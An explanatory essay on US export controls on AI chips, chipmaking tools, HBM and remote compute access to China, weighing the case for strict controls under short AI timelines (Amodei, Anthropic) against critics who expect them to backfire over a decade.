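# The value of AI chip export controls under short and long timelines

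## AI chips, chipmaking tools and what export controls do to them

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic inside AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls, and has revised them every year since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), their stated aims are to keep China from getting advanced chips and the ability to make them, and to limit the computing and AI that such chips make possible.

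How well the controls serve those aims depends partly on timing. China is spending heavily on its own chip industry and may eventually not need foreign suppliers. Many people in the field also expect transformative AI, meaning AI that could change economies and military power on the scale of an industrial revolution, but they disagree widely about when it will arrive. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a March 2025 brief from the International Center for Law and Economics, treats that arrival date as the most important consideration in setting policy. Understanding why requires knowing what goes into a chip and where a government can interrupt its production.

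### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia, the American company whose AI chips most developers prefer, designs its chips with specialised software, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. Google, Amazon and AMD design competing chips. The leading Chinese designer is Huawei, the telecoms company, which sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller Chinese firms sell theirs in lower numbers. Nvidia keeps its customers partly through CUDA, the software programmers use to run its chips. CUDA is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that developers often find CANN unstable and poorly documented. They examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90% had been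 trained on Western hardware.

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more. Finer patterns let the fab fit more transistors into the same area. Each generation of this process is called a node, and manufacturers label nodes in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm. The labels no longer match any length on the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer and denser generation.

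The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method, uses light of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5 nanometres and prints much finer features. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has none. SMIC instead uses multi-patterning, which prints one fine layer in several passes of a DUV machine. It was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, according to the analyst Gregory Allen, quoted by ICLE. But each extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of error. Blablová and Rahman give reported yields, the share of chips that work, of under 50% for SMIC at 7 nm and 90% for TSMC.

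The logic die, the part of the chip that calculates, can store only a small fraction of a large model. The rest sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the die to shorten the distance data travels. Three companies dominate the HBM market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Huawei was also buying from them, mostly from Samsung, when the US moved to restrict HBM in December 2024, according to Allen's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT) leads China's effort to make its own HBM.

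Packaging joins the logic die and memory on a common base, and it can change a product substantially even when the processor stays the same. Nvidia's H100 has one logic die and five HBM stacks. Its successor, the H200, has the same die but six stacks of a newer kind of HBM, which makes it better at running models, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

Server makers then mount the packages in racks, and a data centre links thousands of them to work on one model. These links matter almost as much as the chips, and Nvidia's NVLink moves data between chips at up to 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 64 for the common PCIe 4.0 standard. Huawei's own link had less than half of NVLink's bandwidth in 2025. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the AI computing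 capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Training, inference and the H100-equivalent

Computing power, or compute, has two main uses in AI: training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers (parameters) until its outputs are good. Inference runs the finished model, which produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Because inference also requires compute, a country short of compute may have a good model but be unable to run many copies of it.

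To add up chips of different makes, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them to H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents by peak speed leaves out other aspects of performance, which matters for the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China after the US tightened its rules in October 2023. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* lists the H20's peak speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives 1,979 trillion for the H100. Each H20 therefore counts as about 0.15 of an H100. On this basis, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts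 the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China probably bought into about 224,000 H100-equivalents.

The chips rank differently by memory. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) gives the H200's memory figures in the table below, and Blablová and Rahman give those for Huawei's Ascend 910C. The 910C's score is calculated from ChinaTalk's totals.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
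|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 128 | 3.2 |

Bandwidth matters because the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory for every token. Suppose a model fits on one chip and requires reading 20 gigabytes per token. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 168 tokens a second for a single user, while an H20 can produce at most 200. The H20's slower arithmetic doesn't hold it back here because the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. Its advantage shrinks when an operator serves many users together, because the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again.

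The chip analysts Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, judged the H20 more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, close to what the bandwidth figures alone would predict. Counting an H20 as 0.15 H100-equivalents is fairer for training, which is heavy on arithmetic, but a national total calculated this way understates how much AI a country can run if much of its stock is H20s.

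This mismatch has been growing for years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that 16-bit arithmetic speed in Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows more than a hundredfold in a decade and bandwidth about eightfold. Epoch AI published an index for inference in November 2026 that accounts for memory and the links between chips, but most published estimates of national compute still use the older unit.

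### How a control works in law

BIS controls these exports through the Commerce Control List, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter has to apply for a licence to send a listed good to certain destinations. CSIS points out that what newspapers call a ban is usually a licence requirement with an announced "presumption of denial". BIS can therefore loosen a control without changing the list, as it did in January 2026 when it moved chips of the H200's class from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough supply.

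The list entry for AI chips, number 3A090, measures them in a unit of its own, total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of combined multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so TPP is the speed on the datasheet times the number of bits in each input. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, the main threshold. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

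Lower thresholds apply to chips with a high performance density, meaning TPP per square millimetre of die. Without them, a designer could avoid the limit by selling the same silicon in smaller pieces. One of these lower tiers starts at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 falls just below it at 2,368 (296 × 8). Nvidia kept the H20's TPP down by using only 78 of the 144 processing blocks in the full design, but could still give it fast memory because the formula doesn't count bandwidth. BIS closed that gap in April 2025 with a separate licence requirement for the H20, then approved sales again that August.

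Other controls apply to specific buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, including Huawei and SMIC, and exporters need a licence to supply them. Gaps in the list weaken it. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that CXMT was still not listed and could go on buying American chipmaking tools. The service also described how Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

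These controls would achieve little if they bound only American companies, since TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML are all foreign. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US licensing to goods made abroad if their maker used American technology, software or equipment. BIS applied a version of it to Huawei's chip suppliers in 2020 and used the rule for HBM in December 2024. Samsung and SK Hynix make all their chips with American tools, so their sales of advanced HBM to China need an American licence. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal summary of the 2022 measures, notes that every high-end chip in the world has some connection to the United States, which gives the rule a very wide reach.

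Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains why governments regulate AI through hardware. Large clusters draw enough power for outsiders to detect them, sellers can withhold chips from particular buyers, and regulators can set limits in operations per second. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to govern. Ansari adds that export controls themselves provide no way to check where a chip goes after it is sold or what its owner does with it.

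### Chips, tools, memory and remote access

The "chip controls" restrict four different things, though people often speak of them as one policy. It is possible to favour some of the restrictions and oppose others. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, for example, would lift the controls on finished chips and tighten those on chipmaking equipment.

A control on finished chips directly limits the supply of new compute to Chinese developers, starting with the next delivery, but chips already in the country keep working. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance dated 31 May that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm headquartered in China, even for use in a third country.

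Controls on chipmaking tools affect what China can manufacture later. They cover EUV machines, the more capable DUV machines, and equipment for etching and depositing material. A December 2024 rule added 24 types of equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). American citizens and companies also face limits on servicing advanced Chinese fabs, which matters because these machines need constant maintenance.

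High-bandwidth memory (HBM) falls between AI chips and chipmaking tools. It is a finished product, but Huawei needs it as a component, because a working logic die cannot become a competitive AI chip without enough of it. The control applies to memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area, but exempts HBM already packaged with a processor. An H20 therefore counts as a processor under the rules, whatever memory it carries, while the same memory stacks sold separately to Huawei would need a licence.

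Remote access means renting compute in a data centre abroad, which lets Chinese firms use chips without importing or owning them. For four years the rules largely allowed this. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence if they want to keep such customers. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

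### The claim about timelines

ICLE describes two futures. In the first, transformative AI arrives within two or three years, while China still depends on foreign chips. Export controls would then limit how much advanced AI China could deploy, even if its developers had built or copied a model as good as the American ones. For this point ICLE relies on Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, who argues that a trained model does almost nothing by itself, because the economic and military gains come from running it at scale, which takes a great deal of compute. In the second future, transformative AI takes ten years or more. By then China will probably have its own chipmaking capacity, and the controls will mainly have cost Nvidia and other American firms revenue and hastened Chinese self-sufficiency. ICLE does not choose between the two, but it wants officials to say openly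 which forecast they are relying on.

Patel summarized the argument in February 2025 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*). "China will win because of these restrictions long-term," he said, "unless AI does something in the short-term". ICLE quotes only this line, which makes Patel sound like an opponent of the controls, but he immediately added that he expects AI to make massive changes to society in the short to medium term.

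On this claim, the controls are worth most if transformative AI arrives before China becomes independent of foreign chips. ICLE's scenarios cover only the easy cases, where it is clear which comes first. Patel put the dividing line somewhere between five and ten years. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher on the same podcast, guessed that very powerful AI would arrive in 2030 or a little later, which is too late for ICLE's short scenario and too early for its long one. For dates like that, the value of the controls depends on how fast China can replace foreign chips, tools and memory, and the brief gives no estimate of this beyond supposing that ten years would be enough.

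## The case that controls matter most if transformative AI comes soon

The best-known advocate of strict controls on these grounds is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models and cost less to train. A week later, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 had not undermined the case for the controls.

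The argument is that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything is only a few years away, and that developers will need millions of chips to build and run it. On this view, China can't make that many chips in time and, if the controls hold, can't buy them either. Whoever builds such AI first can make the lead last, or at least use it before others catch up. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true, and the last is the least secure.

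### Millions of chips by 2026 or 2027

Amodei thought such AI would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build. The forecast rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers train them with more compute. In Amodei's hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%.

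Training also gets cheaper. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and saw DeepSeek's savings as part of that trend. This may not reduce developers' need for chips. A company that spent $100 million on a model last year could match it for $25 million this year, or spend $100 million again and get a model that would have cost $400 million. Amodei expects companies to choose the better model, and to raise their budgets as well, because a smarter model is worth so much more.

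Chips matter for running a model as well as for training it. In a later essay, reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei predicts that by about 2027 clusters will be big enough to run millions of copies of a model, each working faster than a person. He compares this to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think China could probably steal the training recipe for a system that automates AI research, and maybe the model itself. Stealing the model would not be enough, though, because China would also need the chips to run all those copies.

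Amodei noted that Huawei's chips were well behind Nvidia's and that Huawei had no significant cluster outside China. He thought China could not make up for this by smuggling in millions of chips, because traders can hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide $10 billion. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, so a million would cost about $20 billion. US prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. At the same price per chip, that would buy at most about 125,000 chips. This is well above the "few tens of thousands" that Amodei said the controls were never meant to stop, but only an eighth of a million.

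Amodei then describes two possible worlds. If China gets millions of chips, the world is "bipolar", and both the United States and China have very powerful AI. Amodei doubts that the two would stay balanced, since China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China doesn't get the chips, the world is "unipolar", and only the United States and its allies have such models. Amodei concludes that well-enforced export controls are the most important factor in determining which world results.

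### The lead Anthropic hopes for

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the same case with a slightly later date. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two versions of that year. In one, the US has tightened its controls and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones). American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't get models comparable to the American releases of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the US has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China also puts them to use faster at home and sells them cheaply abroad. Anthropic warns that the chance to secure the larger lead may not last long.

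That lead would be much bigger than the current one, which Anthropic put at "at least several months" in May. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic estimated that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. Amodei told ChinaTalk after R1's release that DeepSeek would need far more chips to keep making models near the frontier. Chinese developers have stayed fairly close since then, so the controls would have to hold them back more than they have so far.

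Anthropic says Chinese developers have made up for their lack of chips by smuggling them, renting them in other countries and distilling American models. If that is right, closing those routes should widen the gap. The US rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 restricts renting, so the next year or two should provide some evidence.

To show how far behind China is in hardware, Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that with tighter controls the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic doesn't derive its 12 to 24 months from that ratio, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose both countries know the same training methods and put the same share of their compute into their best model. China then reaches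 today's American level once progress has made up for the missing compute:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute here means compute adjusted for better training methods. With a ratio of 11 and Amodei's fourfold yearly gain from better methods, the lag is about 21 months. If both countries also triple their compute every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the lag falls to just under 12 months. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, halving China's compute again would add only six months in the first case and a little over three in the second. Distillation would shorten all these lags, while American secrecy about training methods would lengthen them.

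### From a temporary lead to a lasting one

A lead of a year or two would mean little if China then caught up, but Amodei argues that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. Anthropic's paper explains that researchers find better training methods by running experiments, which take compute, so the side with more compute finds more improvements. As models take over more of the research, each generation helps build the next, and the side with better models and more chips pulls further ahead.

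The acceleration already appears to have started. According to Lifland and colleagues, the AI evaluator METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. At double speed, a 12-month lead contains two years' worth of progress at the old rate. But if China follows the same path a year later, it gets the same acceleration, and the gap is still 12 months. For the lead to grow longer, the leader's advantage in compute or methods has to keep widening.

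Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up research and development in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, spreading a lead in AI to other technologies. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) urged the US to keep as large a lead as possible both in AI and in the scientific and manufacturing fields that AI could transform "in just years, not decades". If AI helps American and allied firms design and make better chips, China will have to advance faster to catch up. However, Chinese chipmakers could get similar help from Chinese models, even slightly weaker ones.

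The military argument for controls depends less on compounding. Anthropic argues that a government could put a new AI capability, such as better targeting or control of drone swarms, into military use within weeks. Even a short lead would then matter if a crisis occurred during it. Anthropic cites its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. With the model's help, the developers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic says that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A lead of a few months gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool.

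Whether a unipolar period would last is much less certain. Amodei's 2025 essay says only that the US and its allies would be alone "at least temporarily" and that it is "unclear whether the unipolar world will last". Theft, distillation or a successful Chinese chip industry could each end it. The lead lasts only if American AI widens the gap faster than these close it, and neither Amodei's essay nor Anthropic's paper estimates either rate. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, and why the argument leaves out manufacturing, energy and logistics. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster, and cautions that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line.

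Amodei's more recent proposals give further reason to doubt this step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Amodei now wants companies to slow down so that safety work can keep pace. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI with little human involvement, while "holding the line on export controls". But recursive self-improvement was supposed to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If American companies hold it back, the lead mainly gives them time for safety work. Amodei believes an extra year or two, about the length of the lead Anthropic hopes to secure, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously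 wrong.

### Forecasts in late 2026

This case depends on transformative AI coming soon, and forecasts by prominent people in the field have moved towards that view, though they use different milestones. One milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. In October 2026, *'It's Soon'* in The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, so in 2028 or 2029. In November, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported that Legg, another DeepMind founder, gave a provisional 65% chance of reaching "Minimal AGI" before 2028. The name suggests a lower bar than AGI.

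The AI Futures Project changed its forecast sharply on 10 November, mostly because of METR's findings. In August its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means AI researchers that a company would rather keep than the best human ones. Lifland and colleagues now all expect such AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

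Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, expects AGI much later, with a median forecast of 2050 (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. This demanding definition probably explains some of the difference. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report and the acceleration that Amodei describes. If LEAP is right, the short-timeline case for controls mostly does not apply.

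The track record of past forecasts favours the earlier dates for transformative AI, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Skilled forecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months typically took between six and eighteen months.

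Amodei's forecast from January 2025 fits that pattern. With a few weeks of 2026 left, powerful AI will almost certainly not arrive this year, but 2027 looks more plausible than it did when he made the forecast. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "a year or two" more of scaling would probably be enough for powerful AI, which points to mid-2027 to mid-2028. His expected date therefore slipped by roughly six months to a year in the 17 months between the two essays. Anthropic has also forecast, more specifically, that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judges unlikely.

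### Who holds the view, and what they stand to gain

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking tools to China. Anthropic sells AI models in competition with Chinese developers, several of which give theirs away. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to this competition in response (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the US was seeking technological hegemony.

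Commercial interest doesn't fully explain Anthropic's position. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, yet when the US moved to allow H200 sales to China in January 2026, Amodei told Bloomberg it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic also restricts its own sales to companies under Chinese control. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* instead criticizes Anthropic for holding its beliefs about China with unfounded confidence and ignoring evidence against them.

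Some people who don't sell AI models make the same case. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, wrote *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) with Amodei for The Wall Street Journal. They argued for strong export controls and predicted that AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis also leans toward this view, despite his warning about the long term. In a statement on American AI leadership, Amodei names the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley as sharing Anthropic's view that selling chips to China would help it reach the AI frontier first. The senators may not share Anthropic's timeline, since they could oppose selling strategic technology to a rival regardless of when transformative AI arrives.

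## The case that controls lose or reverse their value over a decade or more

Most critics of the chip controls accept that the controls hurt China at first. Ben Thompson, writing in Stratechery a week after DeepSeek released R1, agreed that the company would have done even better with more chips. But he argued that refusing to sell gives China a reason to build its own chip and toolmaking industries, which compete with industries the United States dominates. He called the policy "competing through the denial of innovation in the past". A month later, Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* proposed letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and letting TSMC make chips for Huawei.

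The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with corporate and charitable funders, took a similar view in May 2025. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* calls cutting American firms off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease", though ITIF would still withhold advanced chips from the Chinese military and the best chipmaking tools from China altogether. ITIF's president made the case again a year later in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026), which grants that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced firms to accept weaker technology, but adds that "delays are not the same as strategic success". Amodei considers a delay a success if transformative AI arrives during it.

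These critics make a long-term argument because the harm they expect takes years to build up. They think the controls guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, take away revenue that American firms would spend on research, push programmers off Nvidia's software, and force Chinese developers to find more efficient algorithms. None of them relies on a late date for transformative AI, and Thompson wrote in January 2025 that AGI seemed close.

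### Guaranteed customers for Chinese chipmakers

A new chipmaker's early products are usually worse than the market leader's, so few people buy them, and the company struggles to fund better ones. A ban on the leader's chips solves that problem. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, made this argument in May 2025, when he called the controls a failure. According to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’* (2025), Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years, and that the controls had given local firms "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to speed up. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, because Nvidia wants to sell more chips. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* reported that he was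 still warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market.

Nvidia's share has probably kept falling. 快科技's *出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026), a Chinese technology news item that gives no source for its figures, puts Nvidia's share at 55% in 2025 and 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from 20% to 28%. But a lower share doesn't show that the controls backfired, because a ban that worked perfectly would cut Nvidia's share to zero.

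A better test is whether Chinese buyers come back when American chips go on sale again. They shouldn't if the controls have created a lasting domestic industry. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that by the time President Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing had started encouraging companies to use Chinese chips instead. Castro adds that Chinese government agencies and industry associations often oppose a return to American suppliers even when the US relaxes its rules.

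This fits the critics' prediction, but it mostly reflects Beijing's preferences. Chinese AI companies still want more chips than they can get. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, November 2026) reported that Tencent and Alibaba had warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. ITIF's own figures include state chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024.

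The controls may have done more to change the plans of private companies. Castro points out that a firm can't build a billion-dollar business on chips that the next rule might ban. The US, for example, restricted H20 sales and then approved them again within about four months. A Chinese buyer who remembers that might choose Huawei even if Nvidia's chip is better and legal to buy.

Guaranteed customers speed up an industry only if a lack of customers was holding it back. Thompson thought SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, would not get beyond its 7 nm process until a Chinese company could supply EUV machines. If that's right, extra orders will give Huawei more money for research but not many more chips in the next few years. The benefit to China would come later, once that research produces better tools and factories.

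### Lost revenue for American research

ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to support leading chip companies. Each new generation of chips costs more to develop, and sales in China help pay for it. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by Trelysa Long, models what would happen if the US stopped all chip sales to China at once. Long estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would together gain about $62 billion. In this model, most of the lost business goes to American allies, at least at first. This is less likely for advanced AI chips, because the foreign direct product rule also binds allied manufacturers.

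In 2020 the consultancy BCG predicted that a complete ban on sales to China would cost American chip companies 37% of their revenue and force severe cuts to research. The US never went that far, but Nvidia has come close to losing the Chinese market. It took a $5.5 billion write-down after the US restricted the H20 (Dyos 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*), then stopped counting on Chinese sales (Rogelberg 2025, *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts*). In November 2026 it announced a 103% rise in quarterly revenue (Tao and Chi 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*).

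Nvidia could grow this fast without China because it sells all the chips it can get made. Thompson, who opposes the controls, wrote in a summary on Stratechery's *Technology and Society* page that its earnings "continue to be governed by supply". When TSMC's capacity is the limit, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to an American or European customer instead, and Nvidia loses little. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China and couldn't easily sell its stock elsewhere. The lost-revenue argument would be stronger if demand for AI chips fell, as it might within a decade.

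Toolmakers also did well. ICLE quotes SemiAnalysis's finding from October 2024 that the first 24 months of controls were "among the best in history" for American suppliers, as other customers made up for lost Chinese business within a few quarters. But Chinese fabs were still buying as many of the permitted machines as they could, and China accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2023. Those years are therefore weak evidence of how toolmakers would do if the US and its allies cut off these sales as well.

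CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls from 30 leading American and allied chip companies since 2017 and found no substantial evidence that the controls had reduced innovation. But CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes New York Fed research showing that affected American suppliers became warier of dealing with Chinese firms, even ones the controls didn't target, and did not form new relationships with customers in allied countries. Both findings can be true, since a supplier can lose Chinese customers and still grow by selling more to its remaining customers, which is especially likely during the AI boom.

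Satellite export controls are a longer-term precedent. In 1999 the US restricted exports of satellite technology to keep it from China. Merton writes in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that the controls inadvertently strengthened European competitors, and that the American share of the commercial market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Those figures may exaggerate the effect because they start four years before the controls. The American share later recovered to about 50%, mostly because policy on commercial space ventures changed. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* argues that such losses are often permanent, because other countries build their own industries or find alternatives.

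### Software that leaves CUDA

Nvidia's CUDA software may be harder to replace than its chips. Programmers write for the chips they have, and that software makes those chips more attractive to others. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance without seriously threatening its dominance. Thompson blames AMD's poor software, which the leading AI developers don't have time to fix.

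Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia chips have a much stronger reason to fix Huawei's. Thompson thinks this worries Nvidia more than the lost sales do. If companies like ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek spend several years making Huawei's chips work well, their improvements will be available to all of Huawei's customers. Castro describes a wider Chinese industry forming around domestic chips, including companies that make networking equipment and assemble whole systems.

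If this argument is right, we would expect Chinese developers to start by making their models run on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. According to 快科技, DeepSeek has done this since its V4 model. The more important change would be for developers outside China to choose Huawei when they could buy from Nvidia just as easily. So far, the evidence is mostly about models rather than chips. Castro notes that in the year after R1's release, new Chinese models were downloaded more than new models from any other country.

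*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) also found a shift towards open software, which anyone can copy and modify. Around major US policy announcements, the number of copies developers made each week rose by 0.143 per project for Chinese language models and 0.012 for American ones. This is an association, and the Chinese increase amounts to about one extra copy a week for every seven projects. It also isn't evidence that developers are leaving CUDA, because open models run on Nvidia's chips too. But open models could help Huawei later if popular Chinese ones run best on its hardware.

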